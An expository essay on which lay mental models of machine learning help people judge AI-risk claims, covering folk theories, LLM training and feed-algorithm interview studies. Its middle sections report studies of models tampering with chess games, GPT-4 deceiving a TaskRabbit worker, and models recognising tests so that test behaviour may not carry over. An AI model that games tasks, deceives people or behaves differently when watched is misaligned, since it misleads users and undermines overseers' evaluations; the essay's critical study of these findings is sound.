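# Which public mental models of machine learning support sound judgment about AI risk

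## Mental models, folk theories and the test of sound judgment

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, coding assistants and social media feeds all use it. As it has spread, a public argument has grown over whether such systems might pursue goals nobody gave them, mislead their users, or get out of human control. Most people who follow that argument have no training in machine learning, and they judge what they hear using a rough picture of how AI works. Some picture a database that looks up answers, while others picture a script, an autocomplete, or something like a mind.

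These pictures lead people to different conclusions from the same news. Someone who pictures a database will take "the chatbot lied" to mean that it contained an incorrect record, while someone who pictures a mind will look for a motive. Sound judgment about AI risk means believing claims in proportion to the evidence, whether that leaves a person more worried or less. Even an inaccurate picture can help people do this, but it is an open question which pictures do.

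### Wrong theories that work

Researchers who study how people use computers call a person's internal picture of a system a mental model. The person uses it to explain the system and predict what it will do. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report of the US National Research Council, defines it as the user's understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way. A person can "run" a mental model, trying out an action in their head before trying it on the machine. Rote knowledge doesn't allow this. Many users of one operating system printed files by typing two lines of near-nonsense from memory, which didn't help them with any other task.

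That definition centers on how the system works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding one, in which a mental model must support what-if questions about how the system will respond but need not describe its inner workings. People can use a refrigerator's controls, for example, without knowing any thermodynamics.

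A folk theory is an informal, often partial explanation of how a technology works, which people pick up outside formal instruction. In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) found four definitions in use. All four treat the knowledge as informal, but they differ on how far it must describe causes. One reserves the term for non-professionals, which seems too narrow for AI. As Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, researchers and policymakers also repeat slogans like "just autocomplete", and one person can hold a technical account and a folk theory at the same time.

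The classic study of a folk theory at work is Kempton's (1986) *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*. Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households generally and then 12 people in more depth, and inferred two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it near the setting. The furnace has one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but doesn't make the heat come faster. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, and turning it further does make the heat come faster. Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right, and the valve theory wrong. Kempton guessed that a quarter to a half of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. The evidence was thin: at least five of the 12 informants, 62% of the people asked in a Welsh study of 38 houses, and between 24%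 and 46% of 43 college students, depending on what they had heard just before.

The valve theory, though wrong, served its holders rather well. It leads them to turn up the heat when the weather gets colder, which is sensible in many houses because drafts and uneven ducts leave some rooms cold. It also leads a person coming in from the snow to set the dial high for a while. The furnace works no harder, but the person feels warm sooner because walls and clothing warm more slowly than the air. The theory also correctly implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, though the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell. One informant's husband correctly understood the thermostat as a switch, but he insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm every object in the house again in the morning. He was wrong because he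 did not consider that the house loses less heat while it is cooler.

Kempton could not tie theory to behavior directly, because the thermostat records came from 26 New Jersey houses whose occupants nobody had interviewed. In *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, Revell and Stanton (2014) looked for the same theories in British homes. They could identify the feedback theory but found the others ambiguous. In another study, they attributed differences in boiler running time to gaps in the feedback model, which omits the movement of warm air and the rate of heat loss. The pair of theories has therefore held up less well than the point about the husband, that a correct but incomplete account of a mechanism can mislead.

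Kempton still saw a case for teaching the feedback theory, because people can repair it by adding to it, whereas they must abandon the valve theory before adopting a better one. People do not give up the valve theory easily. One informant, Bill, worked out a partial feedback theory under questioning, but seven months later he reported that he had forgotten it and probably gone back to his old habits.

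The comparison with AI is limited because people rarely get to test their beliefs about AI. A householder tests a theory of the thermostat every day by noticing whether the house is warm. A reader who decides that a news story about a scheming chatbot is true, or is hype, usually never finds out whether they were right. A bad mental model of AI can therefore persist untested, whereas the valve theory persists because it works tolerably well.

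### How developers make a chatbot or an agent

A chatbot is a large language model (LLM) with a product built around it. Lin describes much the same sequence of steps as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

The first is pretraining. Developers collect and filter an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so the penalty is large when that probability was low. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty.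 Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Nobody types in facts or rules of conduct. The result is a "base model" that continues text.

Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. An output can earn a reward because human raters preferred it or because a program could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Both methods change the same weights that pretraining set. Lin stresses this because many people imagine a neutral core with a detachable filter on top. Filters do exist, but they are separate software.

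In the last step, deployment, a company puts the model inside a larger system with standing instructions, filters, tools and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick often involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In an agent, the software treats some of the output as commands, such as opening a web page or running a program, then carries them out and adds the results to the text. An agent can book a flight or delete a folder this way, although the model is still predicting the next token at each step.

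People are often confused about chatbot memory. A model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. For each reply, the model receives a limited window of text containing the current conversation. Anything carried over from earlier conversations usually comes from notes or profiles that the product stores separately and adds to that text. A chatbot that "remembers" a user has therefore normally not learned anything, although the company may keep its logs and train a later model on them.

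### Knowing how it works and knowing what it does

Mechanism-level understanding means knowing how developers build, train and run a system, and why that produces its behavior. Outcome-level understanding means knowing what the system does, under which conditions and how often, without knowing how it works inside. *Mental models*, a set of university course notes, similarly distinguishes functional models, which suit everyday use, from structural models, which help with breakdowns but are hard to acquire from use alone. Claims about AI risk mostly concern breakdowns, so this distinction would favor mechanism-level understanding. But a newspaper reader only has to decide what to believe about a system, not repair it.

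Both kinds of understanding vary in depth. "It predicts the next word" is a true statement about mechanism, but people can infer little from it about whether an agent will delete the wrong files. A person who also knows what training does can infer more. A reward that captures only part of what the developers wanted can produce unintended shortcuts, so that person shouldn't be very surprised when a model cheats on a hard task. Whether the cheating could do damage depends on the deployed system, meaning the agent's tools and instructions, and the filters and people that check its actions.

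Anecdotes are at the low end of outcome-level understanding. In a famous example from the document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, the model posed as a blind person to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve an online "are you human" puzzle. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the web browsing because the model could not. Most retellings omit these details. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researchers hinted.

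A rate under stated conditions is far more useful. Researchers had models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and counted how often they tampered with the game. According to Summerfield and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. The definition of tampering still needs checking, because the original researchers also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, and an unexpected move may just be a bad move. A rate is more useful still when it comes with a base rate, which shows how often the same thing happens when the suspected cause is absent, because even an exact percentage is hard to interpret without one.

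### Goals, deception and control

Claims about the risk from an AI model's own conduct, rather than from criminals' use of it, are usually that the model has a goal, that it deceived someone, or that people can or cannot control it. The word "scheming" combines all three. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, analyze its parts and insist on distinguishing capability (what a system is able to do) from propensity (what it tends to do without being told).

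A "goal" may be just an instruction in the prompt, a tendency that training left in the weights, or an aim that the system keeps pursuing against instructions. Only the last is alarming in the way headlines suggest. One check is to replace an experiment's scenario with a harmless one. A model told to recommend dessert A, and also told that dessert B is better, will waver between them, and nobody would consider that a threat. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many frightening experiments also give a model two conflicting instructions, but in a more sinister scenario.

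Deception requires an attempt to mislead, and LLMs produce many falsehoods by mistake. Anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human thoughts, feelings or motives to things that are not human, makes it easy to see such an attempt where there may be none. In one widely cited experiment, researchers instructed models to answer questions about dangerous topics wrongly, and the models did. This shows that the models can do so, but it is almost no evidence that they tend to do so without being told, since following instructions explains the whole result.

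Claims about control cover the widest range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. An agent that ignores a stop command in a laboratory test is much less serious, though not trivial. The reassuring claim that people can always switch an AI system off also needs evidence, and passing a safety test is weaker evidence than it may seem. Summerfield and colleagues report that models can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations at better than chance, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use.

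### What counts as judging well

Two of the standards for judgment are easy to confuse. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right: of ten claims that a person rates 70% likely, about seven should turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to rate well-supported claims above poorly supported ones. Someone who answers "50%" to everything, on a list where half the claims are true, is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell any claim from any other. Someone who gives every true claim 60% and every false one 55% always ranks them correctly and is badly calibrated. (The Brier score, a measure used in forecasting, reflects both.)

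Misinformation research shows why studies need to measure directly how well people discriminate between true and false claims. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) object to studies that show people only false items, because a person who disbelieves everything does very well on such a test. They propose showing both true and false items and computing "discernment", the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones.

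The same arithmetic works for AI risk. Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, estimate the percent chance that each of four alarming claims is true.

| Claim | Evidence | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 tried to rewrite the board in most of its chess games | Supports it | 90 | 60 |
| Models can tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations better than chance | Supports it | 70 | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 tried to rewrite the board in most of its chess games | Contradicts it | 20 | 60 |
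| GPT-4 came up with the TaskRabbit plan unprompted | Contradicts it | 20 | 40 |

Both average 50, so a survey of concern would find them equally worried. But Ana gives the supported claims 80 on average and the others 20, a difference of 60 points, while Ben gives both groups 50, a difference of zero. If both then attended a soothing lecture that took 20 points off every answer, a study that asked only about the last two claims would record a success. Yet Ben still couldn't tell good claims from bad, and Ana would have become too doubtful of the supported ones. Guay and colleagues reanalyzed seven studies and found that in some, belief in true headlines fell as much as belief in false ones, so discernment did not improve. The overview *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) records a similar suspicion that games that train players to spot manipulation may mainly make them more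 skeptical of everything.

All four claims in the table are alarming. If the supported claims on a list were all alarming and the unsupported ones all reassuring, a merely anxious person would score well. A fair test therefore includes both alarming and reassuring claims in each group.

For the same reason, more concern about AI is not the same as better judgment, and neither is less trust. Trust is an attitude, distinct even from reliance, which means acting on a system's output. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI is, how it works and how to use it, is closer to sound judgment, but researchers sometimes test people's literacy and sometimes ask them to rate their own, and the results can differ. Agreement with experts is the most tempting substitute for sound judgment, and lay people do well to listen where specialists broadly agree. But specialists disagree about scheming. Some researchers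 report that leading models readily engage in it, while Summerfield and colleagues think the methods are too weak to support strong claims either way. Someone whose answer matches one camp may have weighed the evidence or may have read only that camp.

Testing whether people can predict new cases avoids some of this, because their predictions can be checked against what the system does. Popowski and colleagues say people understand an algorithm if they can predict its choices on new items, however they reach those predictions. In the chess experiment, models tampered more often when they were told that they could not win by normal play. Someone with a useful picture of these systems, whatever its details, should expect less tampering when that statement is removed from the prompt.

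## The arguments for teaching how models work and for teaching what they do

Two people could get that chess prediction right using very different knowledge. One knows that reinforcement learning rewards results, and reasons that a model will look for a shortcut mainly when it can't succeed honestly. The other knows nothing about training but has read how often several models tampered, and under which prompts. A teacher with only an hour has to choose which kind of knowledge to teach.

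### What mechanism explains

Knowing how models are made helps people understand behavior that nobody intended. Someone who thinks programmers write a chatbot's replies will assume that a vile reply was deliberate. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that readers will misunderstand the episode unless they know that developers "grow" models through training and have limited ability to predict the result. An accidental MechaHitler would be bad in a different way from a deliberate one, because the builders would have pushed the model in some direction and got something they had not foreseen.

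This shows only that an accident was possible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that such mishaps can result from both instruction and accident. General knowledge of machine learning isn't enough to find out what happened with Grok. A reader needs to know what the company changed that week and how Grok behaved before and after.

Knowledge of how models work also applies to systems nobody has tested yet. A measured rate describes one model under one set of conditions, and it may be useless once the company releases a successor. But developers will probably still reward what they can measure, which is often only part of what they want. (Attempts to teach people the mechanism of climate change rest on similar hopes.) Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, say its drafters should know that training a model and running it are separate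 phases, which a treaty could treat differently. But they add that a new algorithm might end this separation, so knowledge of how models work can go out of date too.

A general account of how developers make language models is also too coarse to answer many questions. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 are both language models trained with reinforcement learning, yet o3 tampered with its chess games far more often, and nobody could have predicted that difference from such an account.

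The third argument is that knowing how models work helps people recognize claims that could not be true. If a man says that his chatbot's weights changed during last night's conversation, anyone who knows that weights stay fixed in ordinary use can doubt him at once. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim that AI could never be dangerous because it is "just math". They reply that human thinking rests on enormous amounts of biochemistry, and nobody supposes that this makes people harmless. Their reply defeats the argument but doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous, since a spreadsheet is just math too. Most claims about AI risk are likewise possible, but people can't tell from the mechanism alone whether they are true.

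Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes infer too much from a fact about mechanism. They suggest that people can more easily see why AI won't stay at its current level if they know that today's LLMs have only 1% as many parameters (weights) as a human brain has synapses (connections between its cells). This comparison shows that there is room for larger networks, but not that larger networks would be more capable. The evidence that they would be is outcome-level, because it comes from what happened when developers built them.

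Yudkowsky recalls a Washington conference on AI policy where two programmers were asking attendees to explain transformers, the network design behind current LLMs, and he was the first who could. This worried him, but he and Soares still conclude that people in AI policy probably don't need to know about query, key and value matrices, which a transformer uses to compute how much each token should draw on the others. They are more dismissive of the formula for SwiGLU, a component of many models, which Yudkowsky looked up and did not bother to memorize. They do think it is worth knowing that researchers found SwiGLU by trial and error and jokingly credited its success to "divine benevolence".

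So they argue for teaching a small amount about how models work, largely to show how little anyone understands. This also prepares people to ask a confident expert which experiment or formula supports that confidence. It is a good question, though a layperson may not be able to judge the answer. People can also make good predictions about what a whole system will do without knowing why its components work. Breeders, for example, could predict a dog's temperament long before anyone knew about genes.

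### When a true fact misleads

A little knowledge of how models work can also do harm. Lin lists six misconceptions about LLMs, each partly true, and traces them to four distinctions that people blur. The first is between how developers train a model and how the deployed system behaves. The second is between all the outputs a model could produce, with their probabilities, and the particular outputs someone happens to see. The third is among three kinds of memory: the weights, the text in the current window, and whatever the product stores elsewhere. The fourth is between being competent at tasks and being an agent with beliefs and desires.

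| Misconception | What it gets right | What it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Base models learn by predicting the next token | Training and the deployed system |
| LLMs give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits common patterns in the text | The range of possible outputs and the ones a product's settings favor |
| LLMs just memorize their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Patterns compressed into weights and stored text |
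| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed, but products may store notes | The three kinds of memory |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters do exist, and companies can remove them | Changes to the weights and filtering software |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a humanlike mind | Competence and agency |

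The model behind a chatbot does only predict the next token, and predicting text is not the same as wanting anything. People who call chatbots "just autocomplete" conclude that stories about models pursuing goals must be false. But an agent's predictions can set off actions, so a series of them can work as a series of decisions, each responding to what the last one did. Lin's evidence is about what systems can do. Adding search results to GPT-4's prompt improved its factual accuracy on one test by 33% to 49%, with no change to the model. GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics test where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. If knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't tell us what a system built on it can do, it is unlikely to tell us whether the system will keep working toward a result after something blocks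 its way.

None of this shows that any agent has a goal of its own. Alarmed people can make the same mistake. They may reason that because training pushes a model to reduce a penalty, the model must want a low penalty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this to saying that every animal's goal is to maximize its genetic fitness. Evolution favored fitness, but animals don't particularly think about it.

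The filter misconception leads to mistakes about control, because people who hold it expect the company to be able to tighten or loosen the filter without changing anything else. Lin's test case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But the developers also trained censorship into the weights, so running the model without the app does not remove it. Independent groups that trained the model further or edited its weights reported far fewer political refusals, with its other abilities largely intact.

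The picture of safety training as a removable filter is half right, which is more than the table suggests. People who hold it are right to worry that others will strip the safety training from downloadable models. But they are wrong to think this would leave a neutral core, because the text used in pretraining has its own slant and omissions. They also miss that further training to fix one behavior can shift others, because it changes the same weights. If a company announces that it has trained away a dangerous tendency, the whole system therefore needs new tests, whereas adding a separate filter leaves the model unchanged.

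Lin analyzed these misconceptions but did not measure whether people who hold them judge claims less well, or whether the four distinctions help them. Still, the examples give a reason to doubt one common way of teaching how models work. A lesson that teaches only that a model "predicts the next word" gives people a true premise that they can easily misuse.

### Predicting without looking inside

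The case for teaching what models do starts from how much people can predict without knowing the mechanism. They use refrigerators without knowing how they work, and hardly anyone predicts a colleague's behavior by thinking about neurons. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do.

In the physical stance, a person predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, a person ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, a person treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and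 predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a player might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so.

The intentional stance lets people predict a great deal from very little information because it leaves out the physical details. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian physicist who tracked every particle could make the same prediction, but only after calculating details like how hard the car would brake at an intersection miles away.

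This argument seems to fit LLMs well. Researchers can read every weight in a model and still be unable to predict from the weights what it will do. Records of behavior are easier to obtain, and people can check predictions made from them, as Popowski and colleagues do with simpler algorithms. On this view, public education should describe what models do, under which conditions and how often, and leave how they work internally to specialists.

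The design stance works only while a thing behaves as designed. Dennett says that to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, one must go back to physics. Claims about AI risk are mostly about behavior nobody designed, and predicting an LLM's behavior from physics is hopeless. A record of past behavior helps only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones, and companies change their models often.

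The intentional stance is still available, but an observer using it has to start with a list of desires. For people, Dennett takes such a list for granted, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For animals, Smith and colleagues note that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are usually good guesses, so an observer can assume the desire and infer the belief from the action. Nobody has such a list for language models. An observer has to guess both a model's beliefs and its goals from the same behavior, and many combinations will fit. An observer who knows how developers trained the model at least has some idea which goals to consider, so teaching what models do needs to be supplemented with teaching how they work for the most alarming claims.

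### Does successful prediction show that a model has goals?

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and in a wide range of cases, and that there is nothing further to find out. The obvious objection is that everything would then have beliefs. A lectern stays put, so one could say it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett answers that this story predicts nothing we didn't already know about the lectern. He grants a thermostat perhaps half a dozen very thin "beliefs" about whether a room is too cold, and considers the differences between a thermostat and a person enormous, but differences of degree. He also insists that attributing beliefs and desires is more than a convenient way of talking. Martians who predicted every movement on Wall Street from physics would still miss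 something real if they didn't notice that a broker can order the same shares by phone in countless physically different ways.

Many people reject this standard. Some philosophers hold that a belief requires a particular internal structure, regardless of behavior. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that LLMs have the intentionality or agency that people ascribe to them. It considers an argument that a model's words refer to things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if so, the words could have meaning without the model intending anything by them.

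Experiments can address the question, at least by Dennett's standard. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for the probability that the patient had the disease. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's "degree of belief", from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Weaker models also tended to need more confidence before acting when the same choice was presented as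 a bet.

This is decent evidence that talk of beliefs helps predict what strong models will do. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because most of the decision questions stated what counted as a good result and tested whether the model's belief was consistent. The beliefs were also less settled than a person's usually are. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A statement about what a model believes may therefore be partly about one conversation.

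Deception requires both a belief and a goal, and goals are harder to identify. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining even when the owner is plainly skeptical, it is probably following a habit. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice need not have any goal about what Alice believes.

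Such checks are harder to run on a chatbot than on a dog. Changing the scenario may change what the model believes, or it may only lead the model to play a character. Agents are easier to study than models that only talk, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

Describing a model as having goals is therefore justified when it predicts something that a simpler explanation would not. In the chess experiment, "it wants to win" predicts the extra tampering in hopeless games, but so does "it is following the instruction to win". Instructing the model to play fairly and accept a loss would distinguish these explanations, because only a model with a goal of its own should keep tampering. If the model did keep tampering, whether it "really" wanted to win would hardly matter for safety, since the damage would be the same. The word "wants" would still imply too much if it led people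 to expect resentment or fear, which no such test had examined.

### Starting from the decision

Risk researchers have a third answer, which is to start with what the audience has to decide. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues call this the mental models approach in *Risk Communication* (2001). Researchers first draw up an expert model of the hazard, using the audience's decision to guide what they include. The model is usually an influence diagram, in which arrows connect the factors that affect the outcome. They then hold open-ended interviews with members of the audience, and use a questionnaire to find out how common the beliefs they heard are. Finally, they write material about the gaps and errors that matter, test it and revise it.

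The interviews often turn up surprises. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) recall a study of beliefs about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. People assumed that radon would contaminate a home for a long time, like toxic waste, but the problem is easily fixed. A homeowner who thinks the contamination is lasting has little reason to test for it. Correcting that belief takes more than a leaflet giving the odds of harm, but it doesn't require a full course in nuclear physics.

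The approach therefore covers both mechanism and outcomes. According to *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, earlier frameworks assumed that an audience knew nothing beforehand and needed only numerical estimates of risk. But Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, attributes experts' better predictions to knowing what causes events and where to find information, as well as how often events happen.

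An office worker deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a shared folder needs to know that a wrong prediction can delete a file, how often such agents make mistakes, whether this one has permission to delete, and whether there is a backup. Understanding query, key and value matrices doesn't help with this decision. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same approach to test health chatbot warnings that vary in relevance and in how much they explain.

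The approach fits scheming less well, because it needs an expert model and the experts disagree. Bostrom observes that experts on other risks disagree too, sometimes because they rely too heavily on limited data or read ambiguous evidence to fit what they already think. A diagram based on one camp's view would lead people to that camp's conclusion. But a newspaper reader has to decide whether to believe a particular claim, so the diagram could show the evidence instead: what the researchers told the model to do, how many times they ran the test, and what happened when they changed the prompt. Both camps could probably accept most of such a diagram.

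The evidence for the mental models approach is encouraging but limited. A review, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, found more than 100 papers that had applied it by early 2014, but only 12 of them had designed and tested a communication. All 12 reported some benefit, usually in knowledge, but only five reported assigning people to groups at random. Measuring only knowledge can also miss a benefit. A video about sexually transmitted disease taught young women no more than a book with the same content did, yet at six months the women in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have a diagnosed infection. The review also notes that the same researchers often wrote both the leaflet and the quiz, which favors the leaflet. A fair trial of such material on AI would have to test people on claims the material never mentioned.

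## Interview studies of how people explain feeds and chatbots

Researchers asked people open questions about radon and found that they think of it as lasting contamination. Since the mid-2010s, others have asked similar questions about social media feeds, and more recently about chatbots. A feed is the stream of posts that people see when they open a service such as Facebook, Instagram or Twitter (now X). A recommender system, an algorithm that estimates what will interest each user, selects and orders the posts. By 2014, hundreds of millions of people were using Facebook's feed every day with little explanation of how it worked, so researchers could watch what people do when they have to guess.

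### Blaming friends for what an algorithm did

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. All but one opened the site at least once a day. The researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted something visible to all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the person's own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered anything. They thought they received every post by their friends and missed some because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

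Most of the 15 who knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and seven reasoned that there was too much on Facebook to show it all. Everyone who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many users each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. So looking at a feed every day seems to teach people little about it unless they have something to compare it with. Awareness of the filter could also lead to active use, rather than result from it, since people who suspect a filter have more reason to play with the settings.

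The researchers then used their program, FeedVis, to show everyone all their friends' posts next to the ones Facebook had chosen to display. Several people discovered that friends they thought had gone quiet, or had left Facebook, were still posting. One had taken a friend's silence to mean that the two of them weren't close. Others had concluded that friends had dropped them over politics. These people didn't know that an algorithm was filtering their feed, and nothing in the feed suggested it, so they explained its effects by their friends' motives.

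Many participants were angry at first, but about half came to appreciate the filter during the session, often after seeing that the hidden posts had little to do with them. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and 21 said they had started trying to steer it, for instance by being choosier about what they "liked". One had quit Facebook. The study had no control group, and the changes in behavior were self-reported.

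In the follow-up, one participant reported feeling less snubbed when a post got little response, knowing now that many friends had never seen it. We can learn more about judgment from this small change than from the satisfaction figures. The participant had a better explanation of the same evidence after learning only that a filter existed, without being told how it worked.

Once people know their feed is filtered, they start guessing at the rules. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, collected ten folk theories of Facebook's feed, apparently from the same 40 interviews. People who used an interface with "seams", or visible hints about what the algorithm was doing, could quickly develop theories and made plans that depended on them.

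A theory formed quickly may still be wrong. At the time, Facebook was reportedly using close to 100,000 factors to choose posts, so any rule a person could state in a sentence covered a small part of the process at best. The 2015 paper gives two examples from other research. Some teenagers believed that Facebook favored posts with commercial keywords, so they added product names to their own. Other users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, again blaming people they knew for what the algorithm had selected. The pictures appeared so often because many people liked them.

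### What people use as evidence

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) asked 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students, how Facebook, Instagram or Twitter decided who would see their posts. The interviewers wrote each factor a person mentioned, such as likes or comments, on a card, then asked the person to arrange the cards to show how the service worked.

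Nearly everyone (89%) reasoned from what the service had shown them. One participant's brother kept getting wrestling videos among the cat pictures on his Instagram, and the participant traced them to a single old post that the brother must have liked. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the idea that Instagram ranks posts by location, because posts by friends in the United States didn't come ahead of posts by friends at home. This is decent reasoning, because the student worked out what should follow from the theory and checked it. But the student may also have liked more posts from Singapore, which could have hidden an effect of location.

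Half of the participants combined such observations with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. One had guessed in high school that likes and comments affected Facebook's feed, and became sure when a boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, said the same. This felt like independent confirmation to the participant, although nobody involved seems to have had inside knowledge of the algorithm.

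People also filled gaps in their knowledge with what they believed about the company's motives. One participant thought that Instagram must put celebrities at the top because they bring in money, and built this into a larger theory in which Instagram also rewards people who post after a long silence. Instagram is indeed a business, but many different ranking rules would make money, so people can't work out from the motive alone which one the company chose.

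DeVito and colleagues rated 61% of the theories as malleable and 29% as rigid, and could not classify the rest. They based these ratings partly on a second round of the card task, in which they offered people cards with extra factors. One person, who claimed to understand 10% to 20% of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in the arrangement. Another rejected every new card and trusted personal observation.

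Refusing the new cards may have been as sensible as the first person's decision to accept them. The cards only named factors that people often mention, without giving evidence for them, and the interviewers, as they told participants, had no accurate model of the service to compare with. The interviewers had good reason not to mark anyone's answers, because people speak more freely that way. As a result, nobody knows whether the malleable theories were any more accurate than the rigid ones.

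DeVito and colleagues judge a theory by whether it helps its holder, much as Kempton did with theories of the thermostat. A student from India came to believe that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post on Instagram. After the student started using them, the posts got more attention from the people the student wanted to reach. The theory was good enough for that purpose, whether or not hashtags were the main factor.

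### Metaphors, motives and protests

Asking for a metaphor is a quicker way to learn how someone pictures a system, and researchers can do it with far more people. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, ran three studies with 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597 participants. They collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter, then grouped them using factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together. The analysis produced four folk theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

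These are partly attitudes. Someone who thinks of a feed as an unwanted observer is saying that it watches them and that they dislike this, but isn't predicting which post will come next. The same is true of most of the five folk theories that the media researchers Brita Ytre-Arne and Hallvard Moe proposed in 2020, which describe algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. A person can hold several at once, finding a feed handy while resenting what the company gets out of it.

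*User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm* (Prenga and Horneber, 2025) found all five in interviews with 20 Instagram users and added three more. Some users saw the algorithm as controllable, some thought it influenced what people think and do, and some saw a feed as representative of its owner and used other people's feeds to judge what they were like. The belief in control is the easiest of these to test, because it implies that a user who stops watching dog videos will get fewer of them. Judging someone's character from their feed is riskier. The Facebook users in Illinois also drew conclusions about other people from what an algorithm had selected, and they were often wrong.

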